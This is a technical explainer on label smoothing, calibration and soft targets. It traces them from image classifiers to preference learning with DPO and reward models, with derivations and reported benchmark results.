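# Label smoothing and soft targets, from classifiers to preference learning in language models

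## Hard labels, overconfidence and learning from comparisons

Label smoothing is a technique for training classifiers, models that assign an input to one of a fixed set of classes. An ordinary training label gives the correct class probability 1 and every other class probability 0. Label smoothing takes a small share of the correct class's probability, often a tenth, and spreads it evenly over all the classes, so that training no longer pushes the model towards unlimited confidence. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015), a paper on image recognition, introduced the technique. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) lists later successes in speech recognition and machine translation.

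Researchers have since applied label smoothing to preference learning, in which a language model learns from people's choices between two answers to the same prompt. These choices contain mistakes and disagreements, and softened labels seem a natural way to allow for them. But a method can limit a model's confidence without correcting for wrong labels. The main question about label smoothing, in both classifiers and preference learning, is which of these it does.

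### Logits, softmax and cross-entropy

A classifier with K classes first computes one raw score for each class, the logit z_k. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. Adding the same number to every logit changes nothing, so only the differences between logits matter. Language models turn logits into probabilities in the same way, predicting text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. In *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) treat fine-tuning as a classification problem at each position, with one class for every token in the vocabulary.

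Training adjusts the network to lower the cross-entropy between a target distribution q and these probabilities, −Σ q_k log p_k. A hard target, or one-hot target, puts probability 1 on the labelled class y and 0 on the rest, so the loss reduces to −log p_y. In the example above, the loss is 0.41 if the first class is the correct one.

Now raise the correct logit and leave the other two alone. At z_y = 5 the loss is 0.025, and at z_y = 10 it is 0.00017. It never reaches zero. Rewriting the loss shows why:

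−log p_y = log(1 + Σ_{k≠y} exp(z_k − z_y))

Every term in the sum is positive and shrinks as z_y grows, so the loss keeps falling however large z_y gets. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) contains this observation, and *Bag of Tricks for Image Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) gives the optimal correct logit as infinity. The 2015 paper describes two expected harms. A network that puts full probability on every training label may over-fit, and a network with very large gaps between its logits adapts less readily to further training.

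Expected cross-entropy loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. If pictures of a certain kind show a cat 70% of the time, for example, the best prediction is 70%. Overconfidence can arise because a training set usually contains each input only once, with one label. A network flexible enough to fit every example separately then minimizes its training loss by predicting each label with certainty.

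*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) works out how fast this happens for linear classifiers when some linear rule classifies all the training data correctly. Gradient descent then drives the loss towards zero at a rate of about 1/t, where t is the number of training steps, while the size of the weights grows without limit, roughly as log t. This growth is slow, so going from a thousand steps to a million only about doubles the weights. The direction of the weight vector settles on the rule that separates the two classes by the widest margin. Because the model's choice of class depends only on this direction, extra training can keep improving its decisions while the growing weights make it more confident. The proof covers linear models and only a restricted case of deep networks, so it suggests what happens in modern networks but doesn't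 guarantee it.

Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization*, plotted the same drift in a linear classifier on synthetic data. With hard targets, the logits kept moving outwards during training, but with a penalty on the logits (a family of methods that includes label smoothing), they clustered around a finite value.

### Calibration and temperature scaling

Confidence here means the probability a model gives to its top class. High confidence is a problem only when accuracy does not match it. A model is calibrated if 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level.

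Researchers usually measure the mismatch by the expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it:

ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) · |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

where n_m is the number of predictions in bin m and n the total. Say a model makes ten predictions at 90% confidence and gets seven right. The gap in that bin is 0.2. If it makes ten more at 60% confidence and gets six right, the second bin has no gap, and the ECE over all twenty predictions is 0.1. The absolute value hides the direction of the error, so an ECE of 0.1 can mean too much confidence or too little. A low ECE also does not make a model informative. One that gives 70% confidence to everything and is right 70% of the time scores a perfect zero, though its confidence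 is no help in telling the right answers from the wrong ones.

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) made calibration a standard concern in deep learning. The team compared an older five-layer image network with a newer 110-layer one on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. The older network's confidence roughly matched its accuracy. The newer one was more accurate but badly overconfident, with an ECE of 16.5%. Most of the other networks they tested, on images and on text, had an ECE between 4% and 10%. Calibration was worse in deeper and wider networks and in those trained with weaker weight decay (a penalty on large weights), although the team did not claim to have shown that these were the causes.

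They explain that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can lower the loss further only by raising its confidence. Late in one CIFAR-100 training run, the test error fell from 29% to 27%, but the cross-entropy on test data got worse because the network's probabilities became distorted.

Guo and colleagues also proposed temperature scaling, the remedy that most later work uses as its baseline. It divides all the logits by one constant T after training. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and one below 1 sharpens them. The practitioner picks the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy on held-out labelled data. In the earlier example of ten predictions at 90%, suppose there are only two classes. A confidence of 90% then means a logit gap of log 9, or about 2.2, and 70% means a gap of about 0.85, so a temperature of 2.6 lowers the stated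 90% to the observed 70%. Dividing by a positive number keeps the logits in order, so the predicted class and the accuracy don't change. On the 110-layer network, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%.

Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that temperature scaling is the only linear adjustment of the logits that never alters the predicted class. They also point out that if the model makes no mistakes on the held-out set, the best temperature is zero, which makes the model completely certain of its predictions. The logits grow without limit, as they can when millions of parameters are trained on hard labels, but here only one parameter is being fitted. This can happen just because the held-out set is too small. One fix they suggest is to forbid temperatures below 1.

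Unlike the image models studied in 2017, the more recent ones that Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested in *Beyond Overconfidence* were underconfident on ImageNet, a large collection of web photographs. ConvNeXt, at 86.2% accuracy, had an ECE of 0.094 because its confidence was too low, and temperature scaling reduced that to 0.016. They did not isolate the cause, but they list heavier pretraining, data augmentation and regularisation among the possible causes. A temperature fitted on one kind of data can also make calibration worse on another, as it did for one of the models, EVA, on heavily corrupted images.

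Overconfidence persists in language models, though it tends to appear after pretraining. Mattei and Loureiro describe models as fairly well calibrated after pretraining and less so after fine-tuning by reinforcement learning, and Huang and colleagues found that instruction tuning made several open models overconfident on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The claim that neural networks are overconfident is therefore too broad. The loss on hard targets pushes networks towards certainty, but how far a given network goes depends on the data, the training recipe and when training stops.

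### From labels to comparisons

For many tasks, nobody can write down the one correct output. It is easier to show a person two answers and ask which is better. Each record of preference data therefore consists of a prompt x, the preferred answer y_w and the rejected answer y_l (w for winner, l for loser). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure, in which a language model already trained by supervised fine-tuning on example answers writes both answers and a human labeller chooses between them.

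To learn from such choices, one needs an assumption about how they arise. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every answer a hidden score r, its reward, and sets

P(y_1 beats y_2) = exp(r_1) / (exp(r_1) + exp(r_2)) = σ(r_1 − r_2)

where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u)) is the sigmoid function. The middle expression is a softmax over two classes, with rewards in the place of logits. A reward difference of 1 means that the better answer wins 73% of the time, and a difference of 2 means 88%.

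Under this assumption, if A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, then A must beat C 88% of the time. Circular preferences break this rule, but *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that consistently ordered preferences can break it too, for instance if A beats C only 73% of the time. It also shows that a larger network does not remove the misfit.

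A reward model is a network that estimates r. Developers typically start from the fine-tuned language model, add a layer that outputs a single number, and train on the loss

−log σ(r_w − r_l)

Here r_w and r_l are the network's scores for the preferred and rejected answers, and the loss falls as r_w increases relative to r_l. A second stage then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to write answers with high reward, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

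Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, merges the two stages. They start from the known solution of the second stage. The best model π multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by exp(r/β) and rescales, with β as the strength of the penalty. Solved for the reward, this gives r = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The extra term is the same for both answers, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry difference, and what remains is a loss on the language model itself:

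−log σ( β log [π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] )

Here π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the model being trained gives to answer y after prompt x. The reference model π_ref is frozen and is normally a copy of the fine-tuned model from which training starts. The constant β converts changes in log-probability into reward, and a larger β keeps the trained model closer to the reference. In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) write h for the difference of the two log-ratios without β, which shortens the loss to −log σ(βh). The margin m is βh for DPO and r_w − r_l for a reward model, and both losses are −log σ(m).

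Because the margin is relative, a model can increase it even while the preferred answer becomes less likely, as long as the rejected answer's likelihood falls more.

### The same push, now on the margin

The loss −log σ(m) equals log(1 + exp(−m)), the cross-entropy of a two-class classifier with a logit gap of m and a hard target. The input is a prompt with two answers, and the label marks which answer won. The points above about hard targets therefore apply here too. The loss keeps falling as the margin grows, and no finite margin minimizes it.

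Wills and colleagues give the optimal margin for a pair, with no restriction on the model, as the log-odds of the true preference, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that a labeller prefers the first answer. If 80% of labellers prefer that answer, the optimal margin is log 4, or about 1.4, and if all of them do, it is infinite.

Real data tend to produce the infinite case even where opinion is divided. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, note that a true preference of 80% can easily look like 100% in a small sample. Three independent labellers would all choose the preferred response about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). Datasets commonly have only one label per pair, which makes every preference look unanimous.

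In theory, at the optimum, the language model's odds of writing the rejected answer instead of the preferred one equal the reference model's odds times exp(−m/β). If m is infinite, the rejected answer gets probability zero whatever the value of β, so the penalty meant to keep the model near its reference has no effect. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suspect that separate reward models suffer less from this in practice because they under-fit, with regularisation keeping their scores finite, and that DPO loses this accidental protection. However, *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) lists preference probabilities that converge to 1 as a common failure of Bradley-Terry reward models.

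Margins do not always grow without bound during training. A network shares its parameters across all comparisons, and if it cannot distinguish two similar pairs with opposite labels, the best margin for them is finite. Early stopping also limits how large margins become. The risk is greater when the network has more capacity to memorise each pair.

### Two symbols for softening

Two quantities describe how far a target departs from a hard one. The smoothing rate α is the share of the target that label smoothing takes from the label and spreads evenly over all K classes, so the labelled class keeps 1 − α + α/K. For comparisons, the flip rate ε is the probability that a preference label is reversed, or the weight that a loss gives to the reversed pair, as in conservative DPO, which applies label smoothing to the DPO loss. With two classes, label smoothing gives the other class α/2, so α = 2ε,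 and a smoothing rate of 0.1 corresponds to a flip rate of 0.05. Notation varies between papers. The smoothing rate is ε in the 2015 paper and β in the paper by Huang and colleagues, although β means something else in DPO.

The flip rate can mean either the fraction of labels in the data that are wrong or the value of ε that a developer chooses for training. These can differ, since a developer can set ε = 0.1 whether none of the labels are wrong or a third of them are.

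## What a smoothed target does to the loss and the gradient

Szegedy and colleagues introduced label smoothing in one short section of *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision*, a paper mostly about network design. They wanted to stop the correct logit from growing without limit, and they did it by changing only the target. With K classes and a smoothing rate α, the labelled class y and every other class k receive

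q'_y = 1 − α + α/K

q'_k = α/K

*Be Careful What You Smooth For* (2023) gives the example of three classes and α = 0.3, where the target is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). With ten classes and α = 0.1, the labelled class gets 0.91 and each of the others 0.01.

Szegedy and colleagues also describe this target as the average result of random relabelling, in which each label is kept with probability 1 − α and otherwise replaced with a class drawn at random from all K (possibly the original one). Cross-entropy is linear in the target, so the loss on the smoothed target equals the average loss over these random labels. *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions* (Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues, 2017) tests both random labels and label smoothing on a model that predicts the next word of newspaper text. It reports perplexity, roughly the number of words the model's prediction is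 spread over, so lower is better. Perplexity was 78.4 for an earlier model with the same settings, 77.7 with random labels and 76.6 with label smoothing.

Label smoothing adds noise to the labels. It treats right and wrong labels identically, so if it helps when the labels are already noisy, it must do so by some means other than removing that noise.

The replacement classes need not be equally likely. Szegedy and colleagues proposed drawing them according to how common each class is, but used the uniform distribution in their experiments. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, uniform smoothing with α = 0.1 lowered their network's error from 23.1% to 22.8%. Pereyra and colleagues drew words by frequency and got a perplexity of 76.3, slightly better than with uniform smoothing.

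### Splitting the loss

Write H(a, b) for the cross-entropy −Σ a_k log b_k, q for the hard target, and u for the uniform distribution. The smoothed loss then splits into two parts:

H(q', p) = (1 − α) H(q, p) + α H(u, p)

H(q, p) is the ordinary loss, −log p_y. H(u, p) is the average of −log p_k over all K classes. It is smallest when the model gives every class the same probability, and it goes to infinity if any class's probability goes to zero. At α = 0.1, H(u, p) has about a ninth of the weight of the ordinary loss.

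Since log p_k equals z_k minus a quantity common to all classes, the loss also has a form in terms of logits, which Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MaxSup*, use to analyse it:

H(q', p) = −log p_y + α (z_y − z̄)

Here z̄ is the average of all K logits. Label smoothing is therefore ordinary cross-entropy plus a penalty on how far the correct logit exceeds the average. As z_y rises, the ordinary loss falls more and more slowly while the penalty grows at a constant rate, so beyond some point raising z_y further increases the total loss.

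With ten classes and α = 0.1, if the nine wrong logits are equal and the correct one is higher by g, the smoothed loss is log(1 + 9e^(−g)) + 0.09g.

| Logit gap g | Probability of the labelled class | Loss on the hard target | Loss on the smoothed target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45% | 0.797 | 0.977 |
| 4.51 | 91% | 0.094 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 99.96% | 0.0004 | 0.900 |
| 20 | over 99.99% | 0.00000002 | 1.800 |

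The smoothed loss is lowest at a gap of 4.51, where the model's probabilities equal the target. Its minimum is the entropy of the target, about 0.50 nats (the unit of loss when logarithms are natural). A training loss of 0.5 can therefore mean a perfect fit, and it is not comparable to the loss of a model trained on hard targets.

Huang and colleagues relate the uniform term, H(u, p), to the average distance between the highest logit and all the logits. H(u, p) is at least this average and at most log K above it, so when the distances are large, smoothing acts almost like a linear penalty on them.

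With two classes the formulas become simpler. If m is the margin by which the correct logit exceeds the other, the loss is

(1 − α/2) log(1 + e^(−m)) + (α/2) log(1 + e^m)

With two classes, the smoothed loss is the loss on the given label weighted by 1 − ε plus the loss on the opposite label weighted by ε, where ε = α/2. Beck and colleagues write the two-class penalty as log(2 + 2 cosh m), which is the unweighted sum of the two losses. The penalty is the same at margins m and −m, so it depends only on how confident the model is, not on whether it is right.

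### The gradient and the optimal gap

For any fixed target q, the cross-entropy equals log Σ exp(z_j) − Σ q_j z_j. The derivative of the first part with respect to z_k is the softmax probability p_k, and that of the second is q_k, so

∂L/∂z_k = p_k − q_k

Gradient descent moves each logit in the opposite direction to its gradient. With a hard target, the gradient on the correct logit z_y is p_y − 1. This is negative whenever the logits are finite, so every step raises z_y and lowers the other logits.

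With the smoothed target for ten classes, the gradient on the correct logit is p_y − 0.91. At p_y = 0.80 the gradient is −0.11, so training still raises the logit. At p_y = 0.99 it is +0.08, so training lowers the logit. The gradients for the other classes change sign too. If those classes share the remaining 1% equally, each has a probability of about 0.0011, below its target of 0.01, so training raises its logit. Park, Noh and colleagues (2023) work through the same cases in *ACLS* and conclude that the correct logit no longer keeps rising.

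Even when the model is extremely confident, the smoothed loss still pushes p_y back towards its target. As p_y approaches 1, the hard-target gradient approaches zero, while the smoothed gradient approaches α(1 − 1/K), or 0.09 in the example. *Partitioning for Intrinsic Model Inversion Resistance in Collaborative Inference* (2025), a paper on preventing the reconstruction of private inputs, uses this property to keep gradients from vanishing late in training.

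All gradients are zero when p equals q'. The ratio of two softmax probabilities is the exponential of the difference between their logits, so the optimal gap between the correct logit and each of the others is

g* = ln(q'_y / q'_k) = ln((K(1 − α) + α) / α)

For α = 0.1 this gives the following values:

| Number of classes K | Target for the labelled class | Target for each other class | Optimal gap | Lowest possible loss (nats) |
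|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 2.94 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 4.51 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.9001 | 0.0001 | 9.11 | 1.01 |
| 128,256 | about 0.90 | about 0.0000008 | 13.96 | 1.50 |

In the last row, K is the size of a language model's vocabulary. The gap grows with K because the same tenth of the probability is spread over more classes. With that many classes, a model needs a large gap just to give one of them 90%. Huang and colleagues link the weaker effect of smoothing in some language models to their large vocabularies.

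The optimal gap is the same for every wrong class. Müller and colleagues point out that hard targets instead allow the wrong logits to differ widely from one another.

Real noise also makes the optimal gap finite, even when a method does nothing about it. *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) proves this for a simple model that stores associations between items. A finite gap therefore doesn't show that a method has dealt with noise.

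These optima are for one example with one label. If inputs of a certain kind belong to class k with true probability η_k, the best prediction under label smoothing is (1 − α)η_k + α/K. For pictures that show a cat 70% of the time, with two classes and α = 0.1, the best prediction is 68%, and more clean data will not bring it to 70%. This bias is small compared with the overconfidence it corrects in a network that would otherwise have predicted 99%, but it only adds error to a network that was already calibrated. This is one reason why measured effects on calibration vary.

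### Examples the model gets wrong

The term α(z_y − z̄) always penalizes the logit of the labelled class, z_y, even when the model predicts another class. Zhou and colleagues split the term into a part for the logits below z_y and a part for those above it. They call the second part "error amplification" because it widens the gap between z_y and the wrong logits that exceed it.

The term is a little strong, since training with smoothing still corrects mistakes. Suppose that, with ten classes and α = 0.1, the model gives 20% to the labelled class and 70% to a wrong one. Smoothing changes the gradient on the labelled class's logit from −0.80 to −0.71, and on the wrong class's logit from 0.70 to 0.69. Training still raises the first logit and lowers the second, but both gradients are smaller, and nearly all of the reduction is on the labelled class.

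Zhou and colleagues tested the parts separately on ImageNet with DeiT-Small, an image model. Accuracy was 74.21% without smoothing and 75.91% with it. Using only the part for lower logits gave 75.98%, and using only the part for higher logits gave 73.63%. Their own method, MaxSup, penalizes the highest logit instead of the labelled one and reached 76.12%. The part for higher logits was worse than no smoothing when used alone, but removing it from label smoothing gained only 0.07 points, so it seems to matter little for accuracy in the usual mixture.

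### The confidence penalty

If the purpose is only to limit confidence, one can penalise confidence directly. Pereyra and colleagues did this with the loss

−log p_y − β H(p)

where H(p) = −Σ p_k log p_k is the entropy of the model's output, which is high when the probabilities are spread out. Szegedy and colleagues had mentioned entropy as an alternative to their own term but had not tried it.

Apart from constants, label smoothing adds the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence KL(u‖p) to the loss, and the confidence penalty adds the reverse, KL(p‖u). The divergence KL(a‖b) = Σ a_k log(a_k / b_k) measures how far one distribution is from another, and its value depends on the order because each class is weighted by its probability under a. KL(u‖p) therefore weights every class equally, so a tiny probability on any class can make it large. In KL(p‖u), the weights are the model's own probabilities,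 so classes with tiny probabilities contribute little, and the total can never exceed log K. With ten classes, raising the logit gap from 10 to 20 increases KL(u‖p) from 6.7 to 15.7, but KL(p‖u) only from 2.298 to 2.303.

The confidence penalty still produces a finite optimum. If the wrong logits are equal, setting the derivative to zero gives p_y · g = 1/β, so a confident model settles at a gap g of roughly 1/β. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, Pereyra and colleagues found that 0.1 worked best both as the smoothing rate and as β. At that value, the smoothed loss is lowest at 91% confidence and the penalised loss at 99.96%, but the test errors were close, at 6.89% with smoothing, 6.77% with the penalty and 7.04% with neither. The penalty did clearly better on the newspaper text, with a perplexity of 74.7. Smoothing did better in a speech recognition test, with an error rate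 of 21.6% against 22.0% for the penalty.

In *Generalized Entropy Regularization*, Meister, Salesky and Cotterell (2020) defined a continuous family of penalties that runs from the confidence penalty to label smoothing. The midpoint is a multiple of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence. They trained translation models with many of these penalties and scored them by BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. On German-to-English translation of talks, the score was 35.7 without a penalty, 36.9 with label smoothing at the customary rate of 0.1, 37.2 with a tuned rate, and 37.5 with a tuned confidence penalty. The tuned rate corresponds to α = 0.33, so part of the advantage other methods show over "standard" label smoothing may come from comparing a tuned setting with a default.

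BLEU scores depended much more on the trained model's entropy than on which penalty was used to train it. Normalised mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, was about 0.25 between entropy and BLEU and 0.05 between the choice of penalty and BLEU. At equal entropy, the choice of penalty still had a small, statistically detectable effect, and label smoothing gave good results over a narrower range of strengths. These results favour the view that smoothing works by limiting confidence, because a penalty on entropy did about as well even though it is not based on any assumption about wrong labels.

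Label smoothing is the only member of the family that makes the loss infinite whenever the model gives any word a probability of zero. Meister and colleagues consider this a drawback for language, where some continuations are ungrammatical. A softmax never outputs an exact zero, but the difference is still visible in practice. Among models of similar entropy, those trained with the confidence penalty gave 54% of words a probability below e^(−10), or about 0.00005, compared with 38% for those trained with label smoothing.

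### Focal loss

Focal loss also reduces the reward for confidence, but it has no finite target. Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, designed it for finding objects in images, where easy background regions can outnumber objects by a thousand to one and their many small losses dominate training. The formula multiplies cross-entropy by a factor that shrinks as the model becomes more certain:

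−(1 − p_y)^γ log p_y

With γ = 2, the value they preferred, an example with p_y = 0.9 keeps a hundredth of its usual loss, while one with p_y at or below 0.5 keeps at least a quarter.

Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, used it against overconfidence. They showed that focal loss is an upper bound on KL(q‖p) − γH(p), which resembles the confidence penalty. They also derived the factor by which it changes the gradient of cross-entropy in the last layer:

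(1 − p_y)^γ − γ p_y (1 − p_y)^(γ−1) log p_y

For γ = 2 the factor is 1.22 at p_y = 0.1 and 0.03 at p_y = 0.9. Training therefore starts faster than usual and slows sharply once the model is fairly confident. In their tests, before temperature scaling, focal loss with γ = 3 gave a lower calibration error than label smoothing on all the image datasets, but not on the two text datasets.

Park and colleagues classify focal loss as a variant of label smoothing with constant strength. The two have a similar general effect but different optima. Focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy gradient by a factor that is positive whenever p_y is below 1, so the gradient never changes sign. Mukhoti and colleagues note that, with one-hot labels, the minimum is still at full certainty. Focal loss slows the growth of the logits, and the final confidence depends on when training stops.

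When the labels are uncertain, focal loss has a finite optimum, but *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* (2020) proves that for any γ above zero this optimum can differ from the true class probabilities. For the pictures that show a cat 70% of the time, the best prediction under focal loss with two classes and γ = 2 is about 58%, much further from the true 70% than the 68% that label smoothing gives.

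### Smoothing as a prior

A Bayesian reading treats the uniform term as a prior belief about the output probabilities. *Self-Distillation as Instance-Specific Label Smoothing* (2020) starts from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities, with the parameter 1 + β/K for every class. The most probable output, given this prior and the labels, minimizes

−log p_y + β H(u, p)

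With β = α/(1 − α), this is the label smoothing loss up to a constant factor.

For a single input with c_k labels of class k and n labels in total, the estimate has a closed form:

p_k = (c_k + β/K) / (n + β)

This is additive smoothing, an old method that adds a small amount to every count so that, for example, a word missing from a sample of text doesn't get probability zero. Laplace added 1 when he estimated the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. *Smoothing parameter estimation framework for IBM word alignment models* (2016) derives additive smoothing from a Dirichlet prior in the same way, for an older kind of translation system. With one label (n = 1), the formula gives exactly the smoothed target, 1 − α + α/K for the labelled class. At α = 0.1, β is 1/9, so the prior counts as a ninth of an observation, divided among all the classes.

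Additive smoothing and label smoothing give different results when there is more than one label. In additive smoothing, the added counts stay fixed while real ones accumulate. If a hundred people label the same picture and all say "cat", the estimate with two classes is 99.94%. Label smoothing applies the prior afresh to every training example, so the target is still 95% after a hundred agreeing labels and does not reflect the amount of evidence.

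The prior is also the same for every input, so a sharp photograph and a blurred one get the same smoothing. *Self-Distillation as Instance-Specific Label Smoothing* treats this as the main weakness of the method.

*Robust Classification by Coupling Data Mollification with Label Smoothing* (2024) uses Dirichlet distributions to explain why a picture of a frog should get any "airplane" label at all. With three classes, the likelihood for a hard label has the shape of a Dirichlet distribution with parameters (2, 1, 1), which peaks at complete certainty. Reducing the weight of the correct label without adding any to the other classes gives (5/3, 1, 1), which still peaks at complete certainty. The smoothed label gives (5/3, 7/6, 7/6), which peaks at probabilities of (2/3, 1/6, 1/6). The limit on confidence therefore comes from the probability that smoothing puts on the wrong classes.

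### Different definitions of the smoothing rate

A reported smoothing rate of 0.1 can mean different targets in different papers. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026), which gives 0.1 as the typical value for text models, mixes the label with a uniform distribution over all classes, as Szegedy and colleagues did. Mukhoti and colleagues instead leave 1 − α on the label and divide α among the other K − 1 classes, and *Partitioning for Intrinsic Model Inversion Resistance in Collaborative Inference* calls this version standard. Multiplying α by K/(K − 1) converts it to the rate used here.

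The difference between the two definitions is negligible with 1,000 classes but a factor of two with two classes. In the two-class case, a rate of 0.1 gives targets of 0.95 and 0.05 if it is α, and 0.9 and 0.1 if it is the flip rate ε. The optimal margin is 2.94 in the first case and 2.20 in the second. Software libraries also use different definitions for a setting called label_smoothing. It is α in the cross-entropy loss of PyTorch, a common deep learning library, and ε in the DPO loss of TRL, a library for training language models on preferences, so 0.1 in TRL smooths as much as 0.2 in PyTorch.

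Meister and colleagues use another scale, on which the coefficient β multiplies the uniform term and the ordinary loss keeps its full weight. Their β equals α/(1 − α), so the usual rate of 0.1 becomes about 0.11. Some researchers also allow negative rates, which *Be Careful What You Smooth For* says produce targets that are not valid probabilities.

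## Effects on accuracy, calibration and the ranking of answers by confidence

At the usual rate of 0.1, label smoothing changes an image classifier's accuracy only slightly. Müller and colleagues trained three networks with and without it. With smoothing, AlexNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 86.8% to 86.7%, ResNet-56's on CIFAR-100 rose from 72.1% to 72.7%, and Inception-v4's on ImageNet stayed at 80.9%. The gain in the original Inception paper was also small, at 0.3 percentage points.

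More recent measurements by Zhou and colleagues show somewhat larger gains. On ImageNet, smoothing raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 76.4% to 76.9% and that of the transformer DeiT-Small by 1.7 points. It also raised accuracy on classes that look alike, from 80.9% to 82.0% for bird species and from 90.3% to 91.6% for car models. A ResNet-101 gained 1.4 points, but without smoothing it had done worse than the smaller ResNet-50, so some of that gain may reflect a poor baseline.

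Smoothing can raise overall accuracy while lowering accuracy on some classes. Zhou and colleagues tested a version of CIFAR-10 in which the most common class has 50 times as many images as the rarest. Adding smoothing to focal loss raised overall accuracy from 76.8% to 80.5%, but accuracy on the classes of medium frequency fell from 90.4% to 75.4%.

DeiT-Small was trained with Mixup and CutMix switched off. These methods blend pairs of training images and their labels, which already produces soft targets, so label smoothing may add less when they are used.

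### Calibration with and without temperature scaling

Smoothing has a much larger effect on calibration. Müller and colleagues compared it with temperature scaling:

| Data and network | ECE with hard targets | ECE after temperature scaling | ECE with label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-56 | 15.0% | 2.1% (T = 1.9) | 2.4% (α = 0.05) |
| ImageNet, Inception-v4 | 7.1% | 2.2% (T = 1.4) | 3.5% (α = 0.1) |

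Label smoothing and temperature scaling each removed most of the calibration error on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, label smoothing halved the error and temperature scaling reduced it by more, although the smoothing strength α had not been tuned extensively there.

Much of the calibration gain from smoothing can also be had by training a network on hard targets and then dividing its logits by a single fitted number, the same for every image (temperature scaling). The hard-target networks were miscalibrated mainly because their logits were too large overall. Smoothing can correct this without the network learning anything more about which images are difficult.

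Smoothing has practical advantages. Park and colleagues point out that temperature scaling needs held-out labelled data and assumes that new data resemble the training data. Zhou and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 images with added corruptions such as blur, and measured an ECE of 26.0% with hard targets and 15.8% with smoothing. The error rates were nearly the same (35.4% and 35.9%). But a developer still has to choose α, and the best value depends on the task.

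### Underconfidence from too much smoothing

With ten classes and α = 0.1, a network that fits its targets gives its top class a probability of about 91%. If the network is right 99% of the time, it is underconfident by 8 percentage points. At α = 0.3, its top confidence is 73%, and the gap grows to 26 points.

On a harder task, a model can be well calibrated even when its training target is far above its accuracy on new images. This was true of the ResNet-56 trained on CIFAR-100 with α = 0.05, which had a target of 95% for the labelled class. Its confidence on new images spread out below the target instead of staying close to it.

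Whether label smoothing helps calibration depends on how overconfident the network would be without it. In *On Deep Neural Network Calibration by Regularization and Its Impact on Refinement*, Singh, Bay and colleagues (2021) found that smoothing raised the expected calibration error of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet from 3.4% to 5.9%, the opposite of Müller and colleagues' result. Without smoothing, Singh, Bay and colleagues' network had half the calibration error of Müller and colleagues' and classified only about 78% of its training images correctly, so it was far from memorising them.

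The team then tested the same networks on ImageNet-v2, a newer and harder set of photographs on which accuracy fell from about 76% to 63%. The ECE of the hard-target network rose to 8.1%, while that of the smoothed network fell to 3.6%. ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, but this pattern is expected if the smoothed network was underconfident on the original images. On harder images, confidence usually falls less than accuracy, which increases overconfidence but offsets underconfidence. Hekler and colleagues observed this offset in the underconfident models ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT. Their ECE fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points on the same harder set, while the ECE of older models rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points.

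In *Selective Learning*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2024) report larger harms to calibration. Smoothing raised ECE from 4.8% to 10.5% on Food101, a collection of food photographs, and from 4.8% to 10.0% on ImageNetBG, a test of how far models rely on image backgrounds. Accuracy on ImageNetBG still rose, from 85.8% to 86.6%. On a version of CIFAR-100 in which a fifth of the images had random wrong labels, smoothing instead cut ECE, from 23.8% with hard targets to 8.3%.

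Han and colleagues attribute the problem to smoothing every example equally, which lowers confidence even on easy images where high confidence is justified. Their method uses ordinary cross-entropy for most of each batch and pulls the output towards the uniform distribution only for the examples with the highest loss. This gave an ECE of 3.7% on Food101 and 1.0% on ImageNetBG, but 9.5% on the relabelled images, slightly worse than plain smoothing.

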